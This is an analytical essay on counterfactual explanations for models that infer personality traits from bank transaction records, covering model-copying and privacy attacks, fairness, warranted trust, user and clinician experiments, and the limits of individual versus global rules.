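An attacker copying a model with five features needs four times as many counterfactuals to halve the copy's error, and with 578 features about 10⁸⁷ times as many. The formula assumes nearest-point counterfactuals and a smoothly curved boundary between the classes, which a forest does not have, and it measures error over all possible records rather than real people's. Still, it suggests that customers who pool their rules are unlikely to get an exact copy of a model like the one in the spending study. A rough copy might be enough for gaming, though no one seems to have tested this on personality models.

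People can also have legitimate reasons to copy a model. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that people could use pooled information to judge their chances before they apply for a credit card, since an application can itself lower their credit score. Withholding explanations would not stop a determined attacker, because attackers can work out their own explanations from a model's predictions alone, as Oksuz and colleagues describe. They argue that researchers should compare each attack with the same attack carried out without explanations, because only the difference shows how much the explanations leak.

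### What explanations reveal about people

People can't pool their rules without revealing something about their records. Even if Person G shares only the rule, it shows that G buys tobacco more often than the median user. Oksuz and colleagues therefore treat explanations as sensitive data and describe attacks that reconstruct a person's private features from a shared or stolen explanation.

An explanation can also reveal facts about someone else. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) calls this an explanation linkage attack. The risk arises mainly with methods that use a real person from the training data as the counterfactual.

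Goethals gives the example of Lisa, a 21-year-old from Brussels who earns $50,000 and is refused a loan. The most similar successful applicant in the data is Fiona. Lisa learns that she would have got the loan if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. If Lisa knows the age, sex and city of everyone in the data, and Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp, she can work out that Fiona earns $60,000.

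One remedy is to make the explanation vaguer, so that it fits several people. If it gives an age of 24 to 27, it could refer to any of three women in the example. But the model would approve an applicant with the other stated values only at 24 or 25, so half of the ages in that range are wrong. In tests on six datasets, with each explanation fitting at least ten people, between 85% and 100% of the combinations of values covered by the explanations changed the outcome. In five of the six datasets, explanations based on people from minority groups had to be made vaguer than others, because fewer people shared their characteristics.

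SEDC avoids this particular problem because it does not copy another person's record.

Counterfactuals may also reveal whether a particular person was in the training data, which could itself be sensitive if the model is about mental health. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack by someone who has no access to the model but has collected counterfactuals given to many users, plus a small sample of similar data. The attacker guesses that a person was in the training data if the counterfactuals cluster unusually closely around that person's record.

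On a reoffending dataset of 6,172 people, the attack had an AUC of 60% to 69%, depending on how the counterfactuals were made. On three larger datasets, the AUC was between 49% and 53%, which is close to guessing. Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals are the most vulnerable. Their results support this only partly, because the 69% came from the method of Wachter and colleagues, which invents new data points instead of copying real ones. The size of the dataset seems to matter more than how realistic the counterfactuals are.

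### Is it fair to ask people to change their behaviour?

Cloaking lets people hide a behaviour without giving it up, but only if the company provides it. Without cloaking, a Facebook user can still unlike a page, but a person who wants to hide a song from a streaming service has to stop listening to it there. If a rule names purchases, people have to change how they live to follow it.

Some of these changes would be hard to make. To lose the label, Person B would have to spend less often on pets and vets, which could mean neglecting an animal. Person A would have to go to restaurants and buy clothes more often, but Ramon and colleagues say the app's users generally have low incomes.

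A lender can fairly ask an applicant to pay off debts, because less debt makes the loan safer. But giving up a pet does not make Person B calmer. The employer or insurer who uses the label learns nothing new about B's personality, and the model becomes less accurate if many people do the same. Asking people to change their behaviour is therefore hard to justify when the records of it matter only as signs of a trait.

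The same distinction limits the case for cloaking. A borrower who hides a liking for a band to avoid a neuroticism label withholds very little that a lender needs, but one who hides debts withholds information that bears directly on the loan.

Goethals and colleagues point out that where homosexuality is illegal, inferring someone's sexual orientation could endanger their life. Someone wrongly classified as gay could be in as much danger as someone classified correctly. Telling people there to be careful about what they like would make them responsible for a risk that the profiling creates and restrict what they can say about themselves.

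A company could instead stop making the inference for everyone, but this may not be enough. In 2022 Facebook stopped letting advertisers target people through categories related to sensitive traits. It removed "Hispanic Culture", but journalists at The Markup found that "Spanish Language" was still available. Goethals and colleagues also object that removing every revealing page would take the choice away from people who are happy to be visible. They prefer to let each person decide which inferences to block and have the platform hide the relevant records. For a label like neuroticism, a company could go further and make the inference only when a person asks for it. People would then not have to find out about the label before they could avoid it.

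## Whether explanations make profiled people's trust better founded

People who can choose which inferences to allow need some idea of how much to trust those inferences. Ramon and colleagues give trust as one of the main reasons for explaining a model, but more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

### Trust and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, the paper proposes measuring how much people trust the model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. Warranted trust changes with the model. If people trust a model because of its polished interface, their trust will stay the same when its predictions get worse. That trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good.

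Warranted trust in a model can come from its reasoning or its track record. Jacovi and colleagues compare the first to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies, and the second to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. A counterfactual rule gives some evidence about the model's reasoning but none about its track record. To judge the reasoning, a person also needs a prior idea of what good reasoning would look like, and few people have prior expectations about how neuroticism shows up in bank records.

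Someone can also trust a model to do one thing and not another, so it matters what exactly a profiled person is trusting. Ana might trust the explanation, because someone reran the model without her spending on pets and her label changed. She might still doubt the model, because she thinks she is calm. She may or may not trust the bank to keep the label private. Evidence that one of the three deserves her trust does little to show that the other two do.

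Researchers often measure trust by whether people follow a model's advice. This works for a loan officer, who can follow or ignore the advice, but not for Ana, because other people act on her label. Her trust shows in whether she consents, objects or contests. If she trusts a wrong label, she may never challenge it.

### Experiments with counterfactual explanations

In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods for producing counterfactuals and found that only 21% had been tested with users.

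In one of the more careful experiments, reported in *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge various drinkers to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app's five features were units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the drinker's stomach was full. In the first 40 cases, participants learned the app's answer after each guess. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the result. All three groups then predicted 40 new cases without help.

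| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group trusted the app much more than the causal group did, but did not predict it significantly better. The counterfactual group also predicted the app significantly better than the control group did, but did not trust it significantly more. Differences in trust therefore did not match differences in how well people predicted the app. Warren and colleagues think counterfactuals are no more misleading than plain statements of the result, which fits their data. But everyone used the same app, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted a worse one less.

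Participants also got better at predictions about gender and a full stomach, which each have two possible values, but not at predictions about units, weight or time. This is discouraging for spending data, where nearly every feature is a share that can take any value from 0 to 100%.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used a game in which players fed a pack of aliens. Players chose from five plants over 12 rounds, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the mixture. After every second round, they saw choices that would have worked better. One group saw the better choices closest to their own, while the other saw "plausible" ones, which here means choices that had to appear in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected players to learn more from the plausible ones.

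The opposite happened. Among the 74 players whose data passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, although the difference over the whole game was not significant. Yet the two groups rated the feedback about equally helpful, averaging 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5, and were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered. If people cannot tell which kind of explanation taught them more, their satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of its quality.

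A newer experiment measured what people did rather than what they said. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model. Participants saw either no explanation, importance scores, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. In the last part, they chose 30 times between their own estimate and the model's, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

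Only the people who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the control group, and they did so only when they had full information about the house. Counterfactuals with exact values made no significant difference. Relying on the model was mostly sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But no group predicted the model's output significantly better than the control group, so the ranges increased reliance without clearly improving people's understanding of how the model worked. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether the extra trust was warranted would have required varying the model's accuracy.

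The result may still be useful for spending rules. "Less often in shops" gives neither an exact value nor a range. "If shops had made up less than 4% of your transactions" would give a range, though someone would have to check that the label changes at every value in that range.

There is some evidence that explanations can mislead people. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules thought they understood the app better than the control group, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

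### When an explained decision seems fair

People may also trust a model because its decisions seem fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that explanations make automated decisions seem fairer and narrow the gap with human decisions. In the experiment in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants often treated "understandable" as if it meant "fair", and were more forgiving of errors when the process seemed transparent. The experiment relied on self-reported trust, but the pattern is worrying because an easily understood rule can come from a model that mislabels calm women twice as often as calm men.

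Explanations can also create unwarranted trust by leaving out sensitive features. Keane and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a model more when its explanations avoided features such as gender and race, even though the model itself had not changed.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how just people find automated decisions. Participants worried about arbitrariness, being judged by generalisations, and dignity. The style of explanation mainly made a difference when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, the situation being judged mattered more. Someone who receives a single rule may therefore react mostly to a bank judging their personality, whatever the rule contains.

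None of these experiments told people that someone else got the same label for a different reason. The closest is a survey by Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), reported in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. They told participants that two equally good models could disagree about a person, for example about whether to interview a job applicant. This made participants more doubtful that the outcomes were fair, but it did not make them think that using a model was inappropriate. They wanted a human expert to decide the disputed cases, and strongly opposed choosing at random or keeping the first model's answer.

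In that survey, the applicant's result depended on which model the company happened to use. Ana and Ben get the same label from the same model, but for different reasons. People might mind a difference in reasons less, but they might also mistake it for the arbitrariness that Meyer and colleagues describe.

### People who saw inferences about themselves

Participants in the alcohol and house-price experiments had little at stake. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of profiled people. They built a tool that infers things about a person, including psychological traits, from their ChatGPT history and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves.

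The 18 participants judged 77% of the inferences to be accurate and were mostly more curious than upset. Their comfort averaged 4 out of 5, although 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 3.2 for inferences that people found intrusive but unsurprising, and only 1.7 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. Fifteen participants were troubled by how the system could have known. A counterfactual rule explains part of this, but we cannot tell from this study whether seeing the supporting messages helped, because every participant saw them.

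Believing an inference was accurate did not always make participants comfortable with it either. They were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered wrong and 15 they considered right. One woman objected that the system had inferred a lasting habit from a single request. Her objection is a sound reason for distrust because it concerns how the system drew its conclusion from the evidence.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. Participants saw the platform as a party they had chosen to deal with. Users of a savings app might similarly accept a personality label that helps them save but object if a lender gets it. People can't tell from a rule about shops and subscriptions who receives the label, so the rule gives them no reason to trust the provider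 more.

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports on people who saw what AI had inferred from their own phones. Those who were comfortable with an accurate inference most often said it was not sensitive. A few said it was not specific or would apply to many people. If this carries over to explanations, a rule that fits only one person could make that person less comfortable.

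Both studies asked people about themselves, but they measured comfort, not trust. None of the studies above gave people a counterfactual rule for their own personality label and then checked whether their trust followed the model's reliability, so the effect on profiled people is still a matter of argument. Ramon and colleagues call individual rules more "personally relevant" than general ones, but report no test of how the app's users reacted to them.

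### "You spent too often in shops, so you are neurotic"

Suppose Person D from the spending study receives this message. It misstates the rule. The model would not have put D in the class if D had made a smaller share of purchases in shops and spent a smaller share of money on subscriptions. The words "so you are neurotic" make a claim about D, although the rule only describes the model, and "too often" criticizes D. The message also has the form of the causal explanations that people trusted least in the alcohol experiment.

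Even a correctly worded rule could raise D's trust because it is personal. D looks at a bank statement, sees many shops, and feels that the prediction rests on a close look at D's records. But SEDC builds every rule from the person's own records, so D would have recognised a rule from a model trained on shuffled questionnaire answers just as easily. The rule would be about D however bad the model was, so trust based on this is unwarranted.

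Comparing explanations with a neighbour could have the opposite effect. Ramon and colleagues describe two women whom the model classed as neurotic. Both fit the same general pattern, with small average transactions, few clothing purchases and little money going through the payment app Square Cash. Yet the rule explaining one woman's classification involved petrol stations, Square Cash and taxis, while the other's involved average transaction size, clothing, fast food and public transport. If they compared their rules, they might suspect the bank of making up reasons. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) that several reasonable explanations can seem inconsistent and unreliable when they differ like this.

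The two women would be right to doubt their labels, but the difference between their rules is a poor reason for doubt, because a highly accurate model could also give them different rules. They would distrust that model just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Showing both women the general pattern as well would clear up the misunderstanding, but it would not make either label more likely to be correct.

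D might instead find the reason trivial, since nearly everyone goes to shops. This doubt is better founded, because it concerns whether the model's reasoning makes sense, but it is still an unreliable guide. Liking "Curly Fries" seems trivial too, yet it was among the best predictors of high intelligence in the Facebook study. People may also react to a rule's length. Keane and colleagues report experiments in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one. D's rule has two, so it may be more convincing than a rule about shops alone, even though the number of features is almost no evidence of whether a particular label is right.

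### A true rule can make a weak label persuasive

D can confirm that the spending records are correct, and the company can prove that the label depended on them. Both checks would also succeed for a false positive, and by the rough calculation given earlier, more than half the people in the class are false positives. The successful checks can still tempt D to accept the label, which D might have treated with more suspicion if it had come with no explanation.

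Martens and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. An explanation can create an illusion of understanding, where people believe they grasp a model that is far too complex for them. Hindsight can then make them think they could have predicted the result themselves. In an invented example, a model predicts that a defendant has a low risk of reoffending, but the explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record. These reasons are so persuasive that the judge ignores the prediction and rejects a plea agreement.

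The company can, however, disclose how accurate the model is. D's message could read: "If you had made a smaller share of your purchases in shops and spent a smaller share of your money on subscriptions, the model would not have put you in this class. Of every 100 people it puts there, about 44 score high on a neuroticism questionnaire, compared with 33 if we picked people at random." The second sentence gives the model's track record, which the rule leaves out, and its figures would change if the model got better or worse.

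The choice of figure matters because AUCs and scores are both easy to misread. D's score of 0.65 means a 65% chance of being neurotic only if about 65% of people with that score have the trait, which someone would have to check.

Disclosure answers the objection in principle, but it may not work in practice. The people who followed wrong insulin advice show that it can be hard to resist a system that seems to explain itself, and people may well remember a vivid detail about their own shopping longer than a percentage. The test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed could settle this. Researchers could give some people labels and rules from a good model and others labels and rules from a poor one, and tell half of each group the model's accuracy. Suppose that people who see only the label and the accuracy rate their trust at 4 out of 5 for the good model and 2 for the poor one. If adding the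 rule raises the rating for the poor model to 4 and leaves the other unchanged, it has made trust in the poor model less well founded.

Jacovi and colleagues also count an explanation as successful when it makes people distrust an untrustworthy model. For the spending model, the best message would probably make D less willing to believe the label. A company prepared to send such a message should also explain why it uses the label at all.

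## What experts can and cannot learn from individual rules

Psychologists and recruiters usually see the labels of many people and have knowledge of the field that a model lacks. They may want a counterfactual rule to help them judge one person's label, find errors in the model or learn about the trait. Rules are most useful for judging a single label and least useful for learning about the trait.

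### Judging one case

Ramon and colleagues give an invented example of a model that infers depression from web searches. The model flags someone, and the rule traces the label to their search for "symptoms of depression". An expert can then look at what else the person did online around the time of that search, instead of first going through hundreds of searches to find it. The person had repeatedly logged in to the website of Columbia University's psychology department. Psychology students have an ordinary reason to look up symptoms, so the label is probably a false positive.

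The expert adds knowledge of what psychology students do. Even if the model's features included the logins, the training data may have had too few psychology students for the model to learn how to interpret those logins. The expert's knowledge is a reason to ignore the search, but it isn't evidence that the student is well, since psychology students can be depressed too.

An expert also has to explain away every part of the rule. Suppose the rule is two searches, "symptoms of depression" and "can't sleep". If it is irreducible, the model would still flag the student without the first search, so learning that only this search was for coursework would not undermine the label. Seeing several rules also helps. Ana's label has two, {pets} and {subscriptions}. If her subscriptions are for work, an expert who sees only {pets} will not think to ask about them.

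The danger is that nearly every record has a possible innocent explanation. Martens and colleagues warn that explaining a model's predictions can give people an excuse to discard useful ones they dislike. They imagine a credit officer who believes that low income is the only good reason to refuse a loan. After seeing a list of 20 important features, the officer stops trusting a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

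### When experts overrule the model

An expert who overrules a yes-or-no label is right exactly when the label is wrong. By the earlier rough calculation, 56 of every 100 people whom the spending model labels neurotic don't score high on the questionnaire, so an expert who rejected all these labels without reading anything would be right 56% of the time. An expert who did the same with a model whose labels are 95% correct would be right 5% of the time.

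In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 ear images with the help of a model that diagnosed 95 of them correctly. The clinicians saw the model's diagnoses without explanations. In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the model's diagnosis differed from the one the clinician had made alone three months earlier. In these cases, clinicians were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted the model's diagnosis and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

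Without the model, the three professors in the study were more accurate than the senior residents (79% against 65%), but with it they were less accurate than the residents (90% against 94%). When they had disagreed with the model, they accepted its diagnosis less often than the residents did. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research that fits this result, in which experts tended to discount even good advice and novices tended to follow even bad advice.

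Explanations might be expected to help experts tell good advice from bad, but the evidence for this is weak:

- Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse. They saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so part of the gain may come from a second look.
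- A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people follow correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

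The most encouraging result is from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 radiologists received 20 cases each, most of them with help from GPT-4, which is now an old model. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

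Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't really support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses misled them more often: they followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time. They were about as likely to follow the advice whether or not the explanation was correct.

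None of these studies used counterfactual rules or personality labels. The dermatologists' explanations pointed to skin features they were trained to look for. Psychologists have no comparable training in what subscriptions reveal about neuroticism, so I expect spending rules to help them less.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, suggest changing the procedure instead of the explanation. They analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake news. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time, largely because they tended to stick with their own view. In the proposed procedure, one person and the AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This was more accurate than giving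 people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. For dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain advice, but the new procedure added 3 percentage points.

If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + pq(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.77, this is 0.89, better than either alone. With p = 0.51, it is only 0.64, worse than the AI alone. The procedure did worse than explained advice in three comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people could identify only 51% of the time. Psychologists judging neuroticism from bank statements might do no better. They would probably need to interview the person before looking at the label and rule.

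### Finding the model's errors

In the spending study, false positives had shorter rules on average than true positives (1.79 features against 2.09). A short rule often means that the person is close to the threshold, but it isn't a reliable sign that the label is wrong, because many people near the threshold have the trait and some people far above it don't.

The table shows that the length reveals little. Its numbers are invented, but they match both averages and the estimate that 44% of labels are correct.

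| Features in the rule | True positives | False positives | Share of labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 63% |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 57% |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 29% |

An expert who rejected every label with a one-feature rule would remove 25 false positives and 15 true positives, and 31 of the remaining 60 labels would still be false. The score identifies people near the threshold better than the length of the rule does, and whoever runs the model already has the score.

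Rules are more useful for explaining errors once an expert knows which labels are wrong, because the expert can then compare the rules of false positives with those of true positives. Suppose "symptoms of depression" appears in the rules of 30 out of 100 false positives. If it appears in the rules of only five out of 100 true positives, the developers should check whether students or other groups are being misread. If it appears in 30 of those too, it does not distinguish wrong labels from right ones.

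This method also leaves out people who have the trait but whom the model misses. If a third of users have the trait and the model labels a third of users, then for every 100 people it labels, 56 of them wrongly, it misses 56 who have the trait. Those 56 have no rule for "high neuroticism", so an expert who reads only rules won't see them.

### Global rules that imitate the model

To see how the model classifies people in general, Ramon and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to imitate it. They used a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and limited it to a depth of three, meaning at most three questions per person. The tree learned from the labels that the random forest gave people, not from their questionnaire answers. For neuroticism, it produced two global rules. The forest tends to put people in the class if they meet all the conditions in either one:

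- At most 0.3% of their money goes through the payment app Square Cash, their average transaction is at most $57.08, and at most 0.7% of their transactions are for clothing and accessories.
- More than 0.3% of their money goes through Square Cash, more than 0.5% goes on subscriptions, and at most 3.9% goes on loans and mortgages.

These rules show that Square Cash matters, but that neither using it nor avoiding it is a sign of neuroticism by itself. Which of the two counts as a sign depends on the person's other spending. A list of important features would hide this.

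Three measures describe how well such rules imitate a model:

- Fidelity is the share of all people for whom the rules and the model give the same class.
- Precision is the share of people *whom the rules put in the class* whom the model also puts there.
- Recall is the share of people *whom the model puts in the class* whom the rules also put there.

Fidelity ranged from 72% to 82% across the five traits, measured on people whom the tree had not seen in training. For neuroticism, it was 79.0%, with a precision of 66.9% and a recall of 58.6%. The model put about 30% of people in the class, so for every 1,000 people the results were roughly as follows:

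| | Model: high neuroticism | Model: not high |
|---|---|---|
| Global rules: high neuroticism | 175 | 87 |
| Global rules: not high | 123 | 615 |

The rules and the model agree about 790 people, most of whom neither labels neurotic. Of the 298 people the model labels neurotic, 123 (41%) meet neither global rule. Labeling nobody neurotic would still give a fidelity of 70%. For openness, the rules have a smaller advantage, with a fidelity of 72% compared with 68% for putting nobody in the class.

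Even if the rules matched the model's labels closely, they could still be wrong about people, because the model is often wrong. If the rules match its correct and incorrect labels equally well, about 39 of every 100 people who meet them score high on the questionnaire, compared with 33 of every 100 users overall.

A deeper tree could match the model more closely but would soon be unreadable, since a tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves. Ramon and colleagues suggest metafeatures as another option for very sparse data, because one rule about "fast food" can cover people who went to many different restaurants.

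Experts can also use global rules to look for weaknesses that affect many people at once. The payment app Square Cash, for example, appears in the rules for all five traits. Ramon and colleagues point out that such an app may first attract a particular kind of user and later spread to everyone, so that using it reveals less about personality. An expert who knows how payment apps are changing could warn the developers before the model's accuracy falls.

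### Two women, one global rule

The two women whose explanations seemed inconsistent in the previous section both meet the first global rule for neuroticism. Each woman's individual rule includes only part of that global rule (Square Cash for the first woman, average transaction size and clothing for the second), along with other spending, such as taxis for the first woman.

An expert learns from the global rule that the women belong to a larger group with small transactions and little spending on clothes, which the model usually labels neurotic. This helps the expert decide whether the model should use such features at all. The first woman's individual rule, unlike the global one, would lead the expert to ask about her taxis, and she may have a good explanation for them.

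The expert also cannot use the global rule to work out what would change a woman's label. If the second woman's average transaction rose to $60, she would no longer meet the rule, but Ramon and colleagues warn that the model might still label her neurotic because of other combinations of features. Her individual rule gives a set of changes that would be enough to change the label. For the 41% of labelled people who meet neither global rule, only the individual rule explains the label.

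### Why many rules do not make a theory

Each individual rule describes what would change one output of the model, and more than half of these outputs are probably wrong. A psychologist who read 500 rules would therefore not necessarily learn what neurotic people are like. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why a system refused someone credit from asking why that person is not creditworthy, and say that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble telling these questions apart.

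Individual rules also lack information needed to build a theory. They contain just enough features to change a label, so they may omit common behaviour that mattered to the score. They don't show how often people without the label do the same things, or explain why taxis, clothing and fast food would be related. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish understanding that is accurate about a particular case from understanding that applies generally. They quote the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that nobody can understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, because understanding the shape of feathers requires knowledge of aerodynamics.

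Global rules are a better source of ideas, but they also need testing. Ramon and colleagues found that the model associates conscientiousness with frequent purchases in discount stores and with purchases of clothing and beauty products. They link the first association to self-control, and the second fits earlier research on conscientious people's interest in their appearance. Such agreement is reassuring but easy to find after the fact, since self-control could also have explained an association between conscientiousness and few clothing purchases.

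A less expected pattern is that different payment apps help predict different traits, and Ramon and colleagues propose studying why. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) similarly presents counterfactual explanations as a prompt for research into how the data came about. A psychologist could not test the payment app pattern from the rules alone, and would need new people, their questionnaire answers and information about other possible causes, such as age and income.

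### Conflicting explanations and small samples

Experts who want to learn from explanations also have to choose between them when they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used importance scores such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and most had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan with two explanations, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it. This person would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, although the model and prediction were the same.

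In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were that one method was newer or had a better theory behind it, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

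Choosing explanations by intuition is especially risky for someone who hopes to learn about a trait, because intuition favours those that confirm what they already believe. They don't need to choose between counterfactual rules if rerunning the model confirms them all.

Small samples cause a similar problem even when every rule is valid. All eight published individual rules for neuroticism include spending on shops, but neither of the global rules does. Those eight rules belong to the people with the highest scores. A random sample would be a better guide to the class, but it also has to be large enough. If a feature appears in three of ten randomly chosen rules, the share of all rules that include it could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If a feature appears in 5% of all rules, an expert who reads ten random ones has a 60% chance of not seeing it.
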